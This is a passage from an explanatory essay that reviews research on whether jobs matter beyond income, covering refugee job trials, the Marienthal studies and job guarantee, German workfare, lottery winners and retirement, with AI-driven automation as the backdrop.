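The results also count against Desmond's unpaid alternative to guaranteed jobs, but they don't refute it. Under that policy everyone could have both an income and unpaid work, whereas the trial gave cash and unpaid work to different people. Hsu and colleagues could not rule out that the benefit of a paid job equals the benefit of cash plus the benefit of unpaid work (p = 0.28). A group that received cash and also did unpaid work would have settled the question.

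Wives of employed men gained about as much as the men did and reported less violence from their husbands, but husbands of employed women felt no different. The violence also fell when husbands received cash or did unpaid work. Having a job did not increase women's bargaining power at home, whereas in the first trial both work and cash had strengthened women's belief in their right to make household decisions.

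Fifteen months later, the team returned with a one-week job that only one spouse could take. Hsu, Hussam and colleagues (2026) found in *Household Preferences for Women's Employment* that men whose wives had held the earlier job were 26 percentage points more likely to want their wife to take the new one than men who had held the earlier job themselves. Women who had held the earlier job were 19 points more likely to want the new one for themselves than women whose husbands had held it. This may be partly because people felt that whoever did the job before should do it again. But the men whose wives had worked also saw fewer drawbacks to women's employment in general, so six weeks of work apparently changed some views about who should have a job.

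### How far the result carries

The two trials show that a job can help people even if researchers made it up and assigned it by lottery. That counts against the idea that workers must earn their place to benefit. The trials don't test the rest of Elster's argument, which is about jobs that everyone knows are unnecessary. These workers had good reason to believe aid organizations would use their data. To test make-work, the researchers would have needed another group that did the same tallying for the same pay after hearing that a machine could do it better or that nobody needed the results.

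The alternative to the job was also unusually bleak. People in the cash group could not freely leave the camp or look for a better job, whereas people living on an AI dividend, a regular payment to every citizen from the income AI produces, could travel, study or start a theater company. The refugees had family, friends and religion, and men spent about three hours a day socializing and an hour and a half in prayer. The job still helped, but most participants had lost relatives or neighbors in the violence in Myanmar, and work may help such people more than people who are merely bored.

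The job may also have been more valuable because jobs were scarce. Only five people in a block of 50 to 150 households took part, and few of their neighbors had any work. A wage that makes a man feel important to his family in the camp might do less for him if the state gave everyone a similar job.

The work was also light, at about seven and a half hours a week, the employer never fired anyone, and all the participants had said beforehand that they wanted to work. Hussam and colleagues call their study a proof of concept for these reasons. Eight weeks is also too short to learn whether people would still value such a job after a year or two. The guaranteed jobs in Marienthal from 2020 onward can help answer that question.

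## Marienthal: mass unemployment in 1931, guaranteed jobs from 2020

Marienthal is a former factory settlement near Vienna, in the municipality of Gramatneusiedl, which has about 3,000 residents. Its textile mill closed in the Great Depression, and a study of what followed shaped much of the later thinking about unemployment. In 2020 the public employment service began offering a job to every long-term unemployed resident there. The jobs could last three years, compared with eight weeks in the refugee camp.

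### A village without its mill

After the mill closed, about three quarters of the village's 478 families had nobody in regular work. Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel led a team that studied the families in the winter of 1931–32, and published *Die Arbeitslosen von Marienthal* in 1933. The researchers wanted to do more than observe, so they got to know families by handing out clothes, arranging medical consultations and teaching dressmaking. They also collected life histories, records of meals, school essays and figures from the library and the clubs, and timed how fast people walked on the main street.

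The unemployed men did little with their free time. When the researchers gave them a form for recording their day, many could name few fixed points besides getting up, eating and going to bed. They walked more slowly and stopped more often than the women, who still had households to run.

People also read less, although they had more time. Loans from the workers' library fell by about half between 1929 and 1931, even though the library had stopped charging for them. The Social Democratic Party lost about a third of its local members, and its main newspaper lost more than half its subscribers in the village despite a cheaper rate for the unemployed. Most clubs shrank too. The villagers went on voting much as before, but they gave up much of the activity through which ordinary members can influence a party between elections.

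Other towns had similar experiences. In 1938, Lazarsfeld and a colleague reviewed more than 100 Depression-era studies. According to *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (Kasy and Lehner, 2025), the general conclusion of that literature was that unemployment made people apathetic rather than politically radical.

Marienthal is an unreliable forecast of life without work because its people were also desperately poor. The researchers classified families as unbroken, resigned, despairing or apathetic. Average monthly income, adjusted for family size, fell in the same order, from 34 schillings among the unbroken to 19 among the apathetic. Poverty could explain that pattern at least as well as idleness. A man who cannot replace his worn-out shoes has a reason to stay at home whether or not he misses work. As Kasy and Lehner point out, the study also had no comparison group. To separate the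 two causes, the team would have needed a village that lost its work but kept its income.

### A job for everyone who had been out of work for a year

The employment service of Lower Austria ran the new program from October 2020 to March 2024. It was open to residents who had been unemployed for at least twelve months, or for nine months, which put them at risk of reaching twelve. They first had to attend an information event and about eight weeks of training, or they could lose their benefits. They were then free to refuse the job, but everyone who was offered one accepted.

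Some participants took jobs with ordinary employers, and the service paid all of the labor costs for the first three months and two thirds for the next nine. Most joined a new social enterprise, which paid the minimum wage unions and employers had agreed for the occupation, around €1,500 a month in 2020. Of the 112 people who became eligible over the life of the program, 45 found work at the enterprise, 22 took subsidized jobs elsewhere and 13 found jobs without a subsidy.

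The enterprise employed carpenters, tailors, gardeners and renovation workers. Its staff adapted the jobs to the people, giving shorter hours to those with other obligations and lighter tasks to those in poor health. Participants could also propose projects. A 60-year-old with several degrees, who had sent more than 600 job applications in three years, took a job documenting the history of Marienthal for the local museum. Others planted a garden where anyone could pick vegetables for free.

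Most of these jobs were close to make-work, because the employment service created them for the participants. But the work was not pointless, and participants could see what they had made.

### Two waves and a synthetic town

Kasy and Lehner helped design the program so that they could measure its effects. They paired the first 62 participants by characteristics such as age, sex, education, health and past unemployment. In each pair, one person was chosen at random to start first. The early group was due to start work in December 2020 and the late group in April 2021, so a survey in February 2021 could compare people who had jobs with people still waiting for them.

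That comparison covers only a few months, and the people waiting knew that a job was coming. The researchers therefore also surveyed long-term unemployed people in three similar towns without a job guarantee. To estimate effects on the whole municipality, they built a "synthetic" Gramatneusiedl, a weighted average of other towns whose unemployment had followed the same path over the previous ten years. Ebreichsdorf made up 49% of it and Zeillern 20%. The researchers published the weights before the program began, so they could not later pick the towns that gave the best result.

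The early group had an average income of €1,280 a month, compared with €888 in the late group. They also scored higher on a questionnaire about the benefits Jahoda had said a job provides. The table shows scores for its six parts on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better. The last column gives the probability of a gap at least that large if the program had no effect.

| Part of the questionnaire | Early group | Late group | Difference | p |
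|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from financial strain | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.003 |
| Social recognition | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Regular activity | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Social contact | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Shared purpose | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Structured day | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.17 |

The average gain was 0.11, and the effect of having a job was probably about twice that, since not everyone in the early group had one. But money accounts for nearly a third of the gain. The smallest and least certain improvement was in the structure of the day, where the men of 1931 had seemed most lost. Only 43 people answered these questions, too few to rule out a real effect on any of the six parts.

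Anxiety, depression and physical health did not clearly improve either. A couple of months in a job may be too short to make a difference for people who had been out of work for an average of more than four of the past ten years.

The early group rated its social status no higher than the late group did (0.59 against 0.60), but both scored well above the unemployed in the other towns (0.50). Kasy and Lehner suggest that the prospect of a job had raised people's status before they started work. That is possible, but the towns may also have differed in other ways, and only about a third of the people approached in the other towns answered the survey.

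A year later, when both groups had been in the program for at least ten months, participants still scored 0.13 higher than people in the other towns on status and on the questionnaire as a whole. So the benefit of such a job does not seem to wear off within a year.

This complicates Elster's argument. The program was a public guarantee that attracted television crews, so almost everyone in town must have known these were not ordinary jobs, yet participants felt more recognized than people who were still waiting. But the survey did not cover the neighbors' opinions. Participants were also comparing the job with years of unemployment, and even a job that others regard as charity may seem better than that.

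The evaluation cannot fully separate the effect of the job from that of the money, because the people waiting had about €390 less a month. Kasy and Lehner doubt that the money explains the result. They cite a review of cash payments in low- and middle-income countries, which found small gains in well-being, and an American study, which found no evidence of gains. The trial in the Rohingya camps, where cash alone did little, also supports their doubt.

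### What it cost and how it ended

Long-term unemployment fell by about 1.5 percentage points, to less than 1% of the working-age population. Short-term unemployment did not clearly rise, so there is no sign the new jobs displaced existing ones. Total unemployment fell by about one percentage point, but this could be due to chance, because roughly three in ten of the comparison towns had a drop at least as large relative to their own synthetic versions.

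Over three and a half years, participants spent an average of 771 days in work, compared with 216 for similar people in the other towns. Nearly all of the difference came from subsidized jobs. People who had been unemployed for less than nine months found jobs faster in Gramatneusiedl than in the synthetic town, which suggests that the guarantee did not tempt them to stop looking for work and wait for a guaranteed job.

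Until the end of 2022 the program cost the state €388 a month more per participant than ordinary unemployment support and raised each participant's income by €390. Taxes and contributions returned part of the money. Over the whole period the extra cost fell to €242 a month, as more people moved into unsubsidized work. Estimates of total spending vary more. Lehner (2025), in *Ist die Jobgarantie die richtige Antwort auf Langzeitarbeitslosigkeit?*, gives €1,785 a month, while the OECD quotes an earlier estimate of €29,841 a year. Lehner calculates that covering all 74,000 of Austria's long-term unemployed would cost an extra €345 million a year, or 0.07% of national output.

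The guarantee ended on schedule in spring 2024. Plans to extend it across Lower Austria failed after the far-right Freedom Party joined the provincial government, according to Lehner, and the remaining participants lost their jobs. They had little leverage, because few people would have suffered if they had gone on strike. The European Commission has since set aside €23 million for new pilots, and Austria's finance minister has praised the project. VIENNA.AT's *Long-term Unemployment* reports that the federal government planned to subsidize jobs in nonprofit enterprises in 2026 and 2027 under an initiative called 55+. Neither the new pilots nor the subsidies amount to a permanent right to a job.

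### Germany's one-euro jobs

Many governments instead make unemployed people work for their benefits. In Germany's best-known scheme, participants keep their benefits and receive a small supplement, on average €1.40 an hour, so people call these "one-euro jobs". The work must serve the public interest, must not compete with private business, and must be something nobody would otherwise do. The employment office can assign people to a job and cut their benefits if they refuse without good reason.

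Economists have usually assumed that participants dislike workfare, and some consider this useful because it gives people a reason to look for ordinary jobs. *The Subjective Well-Being of Workfare Participants* (Knabe, Schöb and Weimann, 2015) checked the assumption by interviewing 1,055 people in Berlin and the Magdeburg region in 2008. About a third had full-time jobs, a third were long-term unemployed and a third were in one-euro jobs.

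Interviewees rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. They also listed everything they had done the day before and rated how strongly they had felt four pleasant and four unpleasant emotions during each activity. The researchers scored each activity by subtracting the average unpleasant rating from the average pleasant one, then averaged the scores, weighted by how long each activity had lasted, to get a daily mood. Someone who spent fifteen hours at a score of 5 and one hour at −3 would have a daily mood of 4.5.

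| Group | Life satisfaction | Mood over the day | Mood while working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed | 7.1 | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| One-euro job | 5.5 | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| Unemployed | 4.6 | 4.2 | – |

Workfare participants' life satisfaction was closer to that of the unemployed than to that of the employed. Once the researchers accounted for income, health, education and family, it was a little over halfway from the unemployed level to the employed level. Participants' daily mood was better than that of both groups. They found work far more pleasant than people with regular jobs did, but they also enjoyed most of their free time more than the unemployed did.

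Knabe and colleagues call this a "holiday from unemployment". One-euro jobs lasted only 4.4 months on average, so the good mood may have come from the change of routine and might fade in a permanent job. They argue that the higher life satisfaction comes partly from identity utility, the satisfaction of living up to what one's social group expects.

The survey compares different people at one point in time, and cheerful people may be more likely to seek out workfare jobs. Interviewers also met the workfare participants at work but the unemployed at the employment office, where they were unlikely to be at their happiest.

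### What compulsion and stigma change

Despite the threat of sanctions, 277 of the 341 workfare participants had tried to get their job. Knabe and colleagues could identify only 35 who had not applied and had taken the job for fear of losing benefits. Even these 35 were more satisfied with their lives than the unemployed, by about 1.2 points after adjustment, compared with 0.7 for the volunteers. Their daily mood was not reliably better than that of the unemployed. Because the group is so small, its differences from the volunteers in life satisfaction and mood are not statistically reliable.

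The people who hate compulsory work most may be missing from such a survey. When the city of Leipzig required long-term unemployed people to join a lengthy work program, about a third gave up their welfare payments instead. Some presumably had other work or support, but a scheme that drives people off benefits cannot be judged only by the contentment of those who stay.

Stigma seems to matter too. Knabe and colleagues cite a German study by Melike Wulfgramm, who found that workfare did less for people's life satisfaction when they considered the job degrading, and more when they thought it would help them find regular work. Drawing on Marienthal, Quinz and Flecker (2023) recommend in *Marienthal.reversed* that subsidized work be presented positively to the public and pay enough to keep even part-time workers out of poverty. Better pay may also reduce stigma, since a normal wage makes a job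 look less like a penalty. But if machines did every job better, participants could no longer hope that the work would lead to a regular job.

### One day a week

If jobs can help people even when the economy hardly needs their work, a society might try to share the remaining work among more people. In *A shorter working week for everyone*, Kamerāde, Wang and colleagues (2019) looked for the fewest weekly hours of work that still benefit mental health. They used a British survey that followed nearly 85,000 people between 2009 and 2018, and compared each person's mental health in years with and without work. The results therefore can't be explained by workers being more cheerful by temperament, but they could reflect people finding jobs when their lives are already improving.

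Unemployed people's mental health improved when they took a job of eight hours a week or less. On a 36-point scale of psychological distress, men improved by 1.1 points when they took such a job and by 1.8 when they worked 36 to 40 hours. For women the gains were 0.9 and 1.2. The short jobs therefore gave men about 60% of the benefit of full-time work, and women about 80%. Kamerāde and colleagues conclude that the number of hours makes no significant difference, but their estimates for very short jobs are too imprecise to show that men benefit as much from them as from full-time work.

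There were exceptions. Men who had been outside the labor force, for instance because of illness, showed no clear gain in mental health unless they worked more than 32 hours a week. Women's life satisfaction rose reliably only at 20 to 24 hours, while men's rose with even the shortest jobs.

The researchers propose shortening everyone's working week so that more people can have a job. They calculate that Britain could reach a four-day week in nine years, with no loss of purchasing power, if it took productivity growth of 2.5% a year as free time instead of higher pay. The Rohingya refugees also benefited from a job of only seven and a half hours a week, which makes the British result more believable. But the British jobs were ordinary ones that employers chose to pay for, and a day's work might feel different if everybody were allotted one.

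If people shared guaranteed jobs, a town with forty hours of park work a week could employ five people instead of one. At the wages paid in Marienthal, each would earn only about €300 a month, so they would also need another income, such as an AI dividend.

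## Lottery winners: who keeps working without needing to

Unlike the refugees and the unemployed Austrians, who had little say in whether they worked, lottery winners can keep their jobs, cut their hours or quit. Their choices help show how far people work only for the pay.

Researchers can study whether people keep working without needing to by looking at lotteries, where chance decides who gets the money. Comparing rich people with poor ones would not answer the question, since some people are rich because they like to work. But chance doesn't decide who plays, and people who buy more tickets win more often, so researchers compare players with one another instead of with the general public.

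### How much less winners earn

In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (2017), Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues used official income records to follow about 200,000 Swedish lottery players aged 21 to 64. They grouped the players so that, within each group, only luck determined the size of the prize. In one lottery, for example, people with a winning scratch card went on a morning television show and drew a second ticket that set the amount. In another, they matched each big winner with up to 100 players of the same age and sex who had held the same number of tickets and won nothing. Most prizes were small, but almost 1,500 were worth a million kronor (about $140,000) or more.

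Winners worked slightly less. For every million kronor they won, their earnings before tax fell by about 11,000 kronor a year, or 5.5% of the average. The drop came almost immediately and lasted more than ten years. Most of it came from working fewer hours, about 1.3 a week per million kronor, and Cesarini and colleagues found no sign that winners changed employers or occupations. People who won monthly installments responded much like people who won a lump sum, so winners don't seem to quit on impulse and return when the money runs out.

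The response was larger in the United States. In *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*, Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2023) used tax records from 1999 to 2016 to study 90,731 working-age people who had won at least $30,000. The records do not show who entered the same draw, so the researchers compared winners with people who won in later years. For instance, they could compare a 2005 winner with a 2010 winner until 2010. The two groups' earnings had moved in parallel before the first group won, which makes the comparison more credible.

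To make prizes comparable with a regular income, the researchers spread each one over the rest of the winner's life, assuming that everyone lives to 80 and earns 2.5% interest. A 44-year-old who wins $100,000 after tax could then draw about $4,100 a year. For each extra dollar of such income, households on average cut back on work enough to earn 52 cents less. The winner's household in this example would earn about $2,100 less a year, pay about $430 less tax on its earnings and spend about $2,400 more. Households in the top quarter by income gave up 67 cents of earnings per dollar, and those in the bottom quarter 31 cents.

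### Why the Swedish estimate is so much lower

Economists often quote the Swedish result as a 14-cent drop in earnings per dollar, which makes Swedes look almost indifferent to the money. Much of the gap with the American figure of 52 cents arises because the American study counts the household's earnings before tax, while the Swedish one counts only the winner's income after tax. Golosov and colleagues recalculated both figures step by step, using a Swede who wins at age 30.

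| What counts as the fall in earnings, per extra dollar a year | United States | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Household earnings before tax | 52 cents | 33 cents |
| Winner's earnings before tax | 43 cents | 27 cents |
| Same, with 1.5% interest instead of 2.5% | 49 cents | 28 cents |
| Winner's income after tax, with 1.5% interest | 41 cents | 14 cents |

Tax makes the biggest difference, because Swedes who cut their hours also pay much less tax, so their take-home income falls by far less than their pre-tax earnings. Pre-tax earnings are the better measure of how much people want to work, because they more closely reflect how much work people give up.

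Even on the same measure, the Swedish response is more than a third smaller than the American one. A Dutch study found nearly the same effect as the Swedish one, so Americans may react more strongly to a windfall than northern Europeans do. Golosov and colleagues warn against using one country's estimate to predict behavior in another. The warning applies even more to predictions about an economy that no country has yet had.

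### How many stop working

In the Swedish study, the share of people earning more than about $3,500 a year fell by two percentage points per million kronor won. In the American study, the share of winners with a job fell by 3.7 points per $100,000 won. The average American prize was roughly $160,000 per adult after tax. Of every hundred American winners, about 79 had a job two years before they won, and winning led about six to stop working.

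Most of the American winners still needed to work. The average prize was worth about $8,000 a year, and half of the winners got $1,900 or less, while their wages had averaged about $34,500. Few could have retired on their winnings, so these figures don't show that nearly everyone would keep a job they did not need. Winners of more than $1 million cut their yearly earnings by less than a dollar per $100 won, but that is partly because earnings can't fall below zero.

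Among American lottery winners, those with low incomes are more likely to stop working than those with high incomes. For every $100,000 won, employment fell by 5.2 percentage points in the bottom quarter by income and 2.3 points in the top quarter. Low-paid jobs may be less pleasant, but $100,000 also replaces more years of a low wage than of a high one. The tax records can't separate these explanations.

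Some winners who kept working became choosier about their jobs. With an extra $10,000 a year, American winners were about two percentage points more likely to move to an employer that paid lower wages on average, and about two points less likely to move to one that paid more. Golosov and colleagues suggest they were trading pay for better conditions. Employees who won were also somewhat more likely to start a business earning $15,000 a year or less, but no more likely to start one that earned more. This fits the idea that some people run a small business because they enjoy it. Cesarini and colleagues found neither pattern in Sweden, where income from self-employment fell. If the American pattern held in an automated economy, people with a secure income might still want jobs, but organizers of make-work would have trouble filling unpleasant ones.

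### How winners feel years later

Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, three of the four researchers who had studied Swedish earnings, later asked players about their lives. For *Long-run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-being* (2018), they surveyed 3,362 people in 2016, between 5 and 22 years after those people had played. The invitation letter didn't mention lotteries, so winners had less reason to give the answers they thought researchers wanted. About 69% of those approached took part, and the size of the prize had no clear effect on who answered. The researchers published their analysis plan before seeing the data.

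Each $100,000 won raised satisfaction with life by 0.037 standard deviations, or about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The effect showed no sign of fading and was, if anything, larger (0.058 standard deviations) among people who had played at least eleven years earlier. It is still small. If it grew in proportion to the prize, a million dollars would add about 0.7 points. In the German workfare survey, employed people scored 2.5 points higher than the unemployed on a similar scale, although health and income account for some of that gap.

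The effects on happiness (0.016) and on a mental health questionnaire (0.013) were smaller and could be due to chance. People who are satisfied with their lives nearly always say they are happy too, but Lindqvist and colleagues could still show that the money had a smaller effect on happiness than on life satisfaction. Similarly, cash alone improved how refugees in the Rohingya camp judged their lives but barely changed their mood.

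Most of the gain in life satisfaction seems to come from feeling better about money. Satisfaction with personal finances rose by 0.067 standard deviations per $100,000 won, and the effect on life satisfaction shrank by 73% once the researchers accounted for financial satisfaction. Satisfaction with friends, relatives, home and health did not clearly change. About half of the respondents left the question about work satisfaction blank, probably because many had retired, so the survey provides little evidence about how winners felt about their jobs.

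The survey also measures the effect of having money rather than the effect of giving up work. Most winners had reduced their hours only a little, and the average would not separate someone who quit and regretted it from someone who kept a job they loved and paid off the mortgage.

### The study of 22 winners

Many people believe that lottery winners end up no happier than anyone else. The belief owes much to a 1978 paper by Philip Brickman and two colleagues, *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims*. They compared 22 major winners of the Illinois State Lottery with 22 people from the same areas, found through the phone book, and saw no statistically significant difference in happiness.

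The 1978 Illinois study included too few people to give a precise result. Lindqvist and colleagues converted its result to their own scale and got an effect of 0.014 standard deviations per $100,000, nearly identical to their estimate for happiness. But for the average Illinois prize, worth about $1.2 million in 2011 dollars, the margin of error runs from a loss of about 0.4 standard deviations to a gain of about 0.7. The winners could therefore have been much happier than their neighbors, or noticeably less happy. The 1978 study also had no measure comparable to the life satisfaction question, where the Swedish study found its clearest lasting gain.

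There is also little evidence that winners squander the money and end up where they started. Swedish winners spent their prizes gradually and invested a good part of them, often in low-risk bonds.

### Offering people their own salary

Since few lottery prizes replace a whole salary, one alternative is to ask people what they would do if something did. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, reports a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Jacobs sorted workers into four groups by what mainly motivates them:

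- Intrinsic (33%). They value the purpose their job gives them, what they learn or what they contribute to society.
- Transactional (26%). They work for the pay and benefits.
- Community (23%). They value the company and the feeling of belonging.
- Status (17%). They value recognition and prestige.

The shares were similar across occupations and income levels. This suggests that some cleaners and drivers, like some professionals, value their work for more than the wage.

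The survey then offered workers a guaranteed income if they left their job, rising in steps of ten percentage points up to 120% of their current salary. Most people would leave for their full salary or less, but 20% would stay even at 120%. That share was 21% among low earners, 18% among middle earners and 22% among high earners. In the American lottery data, low earners left work more readily, but that comparison used the same $100,000 for everyone. When Jacobs scaled the offer to each person's salary, most of the difference disappeared, which suggests that low earners quit after a win mainly because the prize is larger relative to their salary.

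Workers' motives made little difference to their answers. The typical transactional worker would leave for 70% of salary and the typical intrinsic worker for 80%. After adjusting for income, occupation and country, the average gap was about two percentage points, or five to six when allowing for people who refused every offer. Nearly one in four intrinsic workers refused every offer, compared with one in five workers overall. So most people who say they do their job for its own sake would still give it up for enough money. Some may be thinking of other ways to find purpose. Workers with non-monetary motives were more likely to say they would volunteer or do something similar if they had a guaranteed income but could no longer do their job.

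Jacobs concludes that a basic income may be necessary if AI displaces workers but might not make up for what they lose besides income. The survey supports this for a sizable minority. Of the four groups, the 23% who mainly want company would probably be the easiest for make-work to satisfy.

Respondents stated these choices without having to give up a real salary. Some may have turned down 120% because they did not trust the guarantee, and others may have accepted a lower offer while planning to look for a more interesting job. Google DeepMind supported the survey, and Jacobs works there as well as at Oxford. The conclusion that money may not be enough does not obviously suit an AI company, but an independent survey with the same result would make it more secure.

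### What winners cannot show

*Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Gabriel, 2026) reviews research on people who do not work, from the unemployed to lottery winners and financially dependent spouses. It identifies three things that affect how they fare: whether they chose to stop, whether they have other sources of what a job provides, and what their society expects and how well it protects them. Lottery winners are unusually fortunate on the first, because those who quit do so voluntarily and, if they miss work, can usually look for another job that an employer needs done. If machines did every job better, people could choose only between leisure and work that a machine could do for less. A winner's decision to stay in a needed job is therefore weak evidence that they would want to work if nobody needed them to.

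Winners also become richer than the people around them, and part of their satisfaction may come from that. An AI dividend would raise everyone's income together. Lindqvist and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't separate the benefit of having more from the benefit of having more than others.

Finally, winners live among people who work. If a man quits at 45, his friends may be busy until the evening, and strangers may still ask what he does for a living. These are reasons to keep a job, but they would weaken if most of his friends had stopped working too. More people might then be happy without a job than the lottery studies suggest. But winners who quit can also rely on clubs, cafés and public services that other people keep running, and on friends with news from their jobs.

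## Retirement: life without work when nobody expects it

Retirement is the closest that today's societies come to an accepted life without work. Unlike a lottery winner who quits at 45, a retired 70-year-old doesn't have to explain herself, because nobody expects her to look for a job. Most retirees also have a pension, so studying them helps separate the effect of having no job from the effects of poverty and shame.

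### What pension ages show about purpose

Retired people tend to report less purpose in life than people who still work, but retirement may not be the cause. People who are ill, bereaved or tired of their work are more likely to retire, and those troubles could lower their sense of purpose anyway. *The Effects of Retirement on Sense of Purpose in Life* (Yemiscigil, Powdthavee and Whillans, 2021) tries to get around this problem with a survey that followed 8,113 older Americans between 2006 and 2016 and asked them every four years whether, for example, their daily activities often seemed trivial and unimportant.

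Americans can claim a reduced public pension at 62 and a full one between 65 and 67, depending on when they were born. In the survey, reaching 62 made people 17 percentage points more likely to be retired, and reaching the full pension age added another 10. Illness and bereavement don't suddenly become more common at 62, so if purpose jumps at that age, retirement is the likely cause. If average purpose across everyone rose by 0.05 standard deviations at 62, the 17 people in 100 who retired because they reached that age must have gained an average of about 0.3 standard deviations.

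Whether retirement appeared to lower or raise purpose depended on the method. In a simple comparison, retirees scored 0.21 standard deviations lower on purpose than workers. Following the same people over time reduced the gap to 0.08. In the analysis that used pension ages, retirement raised purpose by 0.32 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.57). The gain was 0.37 in the first four years and 0.20 in the next four. The later figure could be due to chance, so the benefit may fade.

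This estimate covers only people who retired because they became eligible for a pension. Those who retired at 62 for this reason were 44% less likely than the whole sample to have been highly satisfied with their job, 36% less likely to have a college degree and 48% less likely to have above-median earnings. Yemiscigil and colleagues conclude that the gain came from people of lower status leaving jobs they disliked. That is plausible, but they inferred it from who retired and did not measure the gain separately for people with good and bad jobs. We also learn little from the study about a surgeon who loves her work and carries on until 75.

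Some retirees do feel the loss of work. In interviews for *Technological Change in the Retirement Transition and the Implications for Cybersecurity Vulnerability*, one said, "I am JUST retired", while another, who had disliked the job, did not feel they had lost any valued part of their identity by leaving it. *What Is the Purpose in Retiring?* (Best and Hill, 2020) surveyed 558 people in Hawaii and found less sense of purpose among the fully retired than among workers, but no difference between workers and the partly retired. *Does Being Active Mean Being Purposeful in Older Adulthood?* (2020) found that sense of purpose declined faster among retirees, though less so among those with many leisure activities. Both results could also arise because people with a stronger sense of purpose stay more active and work longer.

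### Retiring from unemployment

Standard economic theory holds that people get satisfaction from what they consume and from their free time. In 2000, the economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton added identity utility, the satisfaction of meeting a group's expectations. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2011), in *Changing Identity*, realized that retirement could test this idea, because it moves people from a group that ought to work into one that need not. If I stands for identity utility, their assumption is:

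I(working age, employed) = I(retired, not employed) > I(working age, not employed)

Retirement therefore doesn't change an employed person's identity utility, but it immediately raises an unemployed person's, even though their daily life stays the same.

The researchers used an annual survey of German households from 1984 to 2009 to compare 2,115 people who had retired from a job with 696 who had been unemployed for at least two years before retiring. They included only people who did not intend to work again, and left out anyone who had retired from a workfare scheme. On a scale from 0 to 10, life satisfaction stayed at 7.2 for people with jobs when they retired, and rose from 6.1 to 6.5 for the unemployed. In a summary for VoxEU, the researchers write that getting married raises life satisfaction by only about 0.2 points.

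Jahoda's account of why unemployment hurts doesn't easily explain this. Retirement didn't give these people a timetable, colleagues or a shared task, and their household income rose by only about 6%. Yet they became as satisfied as they had been before they lost their last job. They remained less satisfied than other retirees, but that gap had existed while they were still working.

Hetschko and colleagues first concluded that the norm to work was "solely responsible" for the lasting harm of unemployment. In a later poster on the research, they claimed only that the loss of identity explains the harm "at least to some extent", which fits the evidence better. Retirement also ends the duty to apply for jobs and the worry about finding one. Unemployed men living with a partner gained about 0.3 points of life satisfaction on average when they retired, but those who had been looking for work gained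 nearly 0.7. Women who had become unemployed for the first time shortly before retiring hardly gained at all. A norm is also most likely to affect life satisfaction, because people rate it by judging their life as a whole. In the German workfare survey, unemployed people were less satisfied with their lives than employed people, but their daily mood was no worse.

*Increases in wellbeing in the transition to retirement for the unemployed* (Ponomarenko, Leist and Chauvel, 2019) supports the main pattern. It followed 2,163 people in 12 European countries and found that unemployed people's wellbeing partly caught up with other people's when they retired. Homemakers and people too ill to work showed no clear change, perhaps because other people had already accepted their reasons for not having a job. The finding that employed people don't gain is less certain because, according to Ponomarenko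 and colleagues, the published 2014 version of *Changing Identity* found that they became more satisfied too.

### When everyone else retires

If the norm causes much of the harm, unemployed people should feel better when others their age retire, even if they don't retire themselves. Van de Kraats, Galama and colleagues (2022), in *Why life gets better after age 50, for some*, tested this with men aged 50 to 62 in ten European countries. The earliest age for drawing a public pension ranged from 56 to 64, depending on country and year of birth. Austrian men could typically retire at 60 and Swiss men at 63, so the researchers could check whether unemployed Austrians' mental health improved after 60 compared with that of unemployed Swiss men of the same age. They left out men who started to draw a pension themselves.

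Among jobless men, the share with signs of depression fell by 15 to 23 percentage points after they passed the early retirement age, depending on the comparison group. They also became more likely to call themselves retired, although they had no pension. Employed men did not benefit, and neither did men on disability benefits, whom nobody expected to work. Women did not benefit either, which the researchers attribute to a weaker expectation that women of that generation should have jobs. The researchers also found no sign that the jobless men felt better because their benefits had improved, a secure pension was getting closer or their friends had more free time.

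The *Journal of Labor Economics* has accepted the study, and Tinbergen Institute's *Why Life Gets Better after Age 50, for Some* (2025) calls the 23-point drop "strikingly large". It may be too large to take literally, since only 27% of the unemployed men in the sample showed signs of depression, yet the estimated drop reaches 37 points after four to five years. By then the share of all men who were retired had risen by only about 20 points. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, especially since the analysis relies on just nine retirement ages.

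### Deaths at 62 and the dispute over memory

Retirement may also do physical harm. A high death rate among new retirees could mean that sick people retire, as NBER's *The Mortality Effects of Retirement* explains. Fitzpatrick and Moore therefore used exact dates of birth and death to study deaths across the whole American population (*The mortality effects of retirement*, 2018). About a third of Americans claim their public pension as soon as they turn 62, and male mortality rises by 2% immediately after that birthday. The change for women is smaller and uncertain. Purdue University, where Moore taught, adds that there was no such jump before the 1960s, when people could not yet claim at 62.

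About one in 80 American men that age dies each year, so the increase amounts to two or three extra deaths per 10,000 men. But most men don't stop working on their birthday. If one in ten did, and all the extra deaths were among them, their risk of dying would have risen by about a fifth.

Yemiscigil and colleagues used the same birthday and found that people gained purpose. Both results can be true, because retirement could improve life for most people who leave bad jobs while a few drink more, move less or see nobody for days. The effect on mortality seems to depend on the circumstances. In *The Causal Effect of Retirement on Mortality* (2017), Bloemen, Hochguertel and Zweerink studied Dutch civil servants who received a temporary offer of early retirement, and found that retiring early made men less likely to die within five years.

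Researchers also disagree about whether retirement weakens memory. In *Mental Retirement* (2010), Rohwedder and Willis compared how well people in their early sixties could recall a list of words in the United States, England and eleven other European countries. People remembered fewer words where pension rules encouraged early retirement, and they concluded that retirement itself was the cause. Bingley and Martinello replied in *Mental Retirement and Schooling* (2013) that pension ages also vary with how long people went to school, which explains much of the difference. In *The Effect of Retirement on Cognitive Functioning* (2012), Coe and three colleagues used early retirement offers from American employers to estimate the effect of retiring. They found no clear effect on office workers' minds and, if anything, a benefit for manual workers.

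If mental decline comes from having too little to think about, a society without jobs could prevent some of it with demanding hobbies or study. Make-work would help only if it were more stimulating than what people would otherwise do. Someone assigned to guard an empty warehouse, for example, might be better off studying chess at home.

### How pensions turned older Americans into a political force

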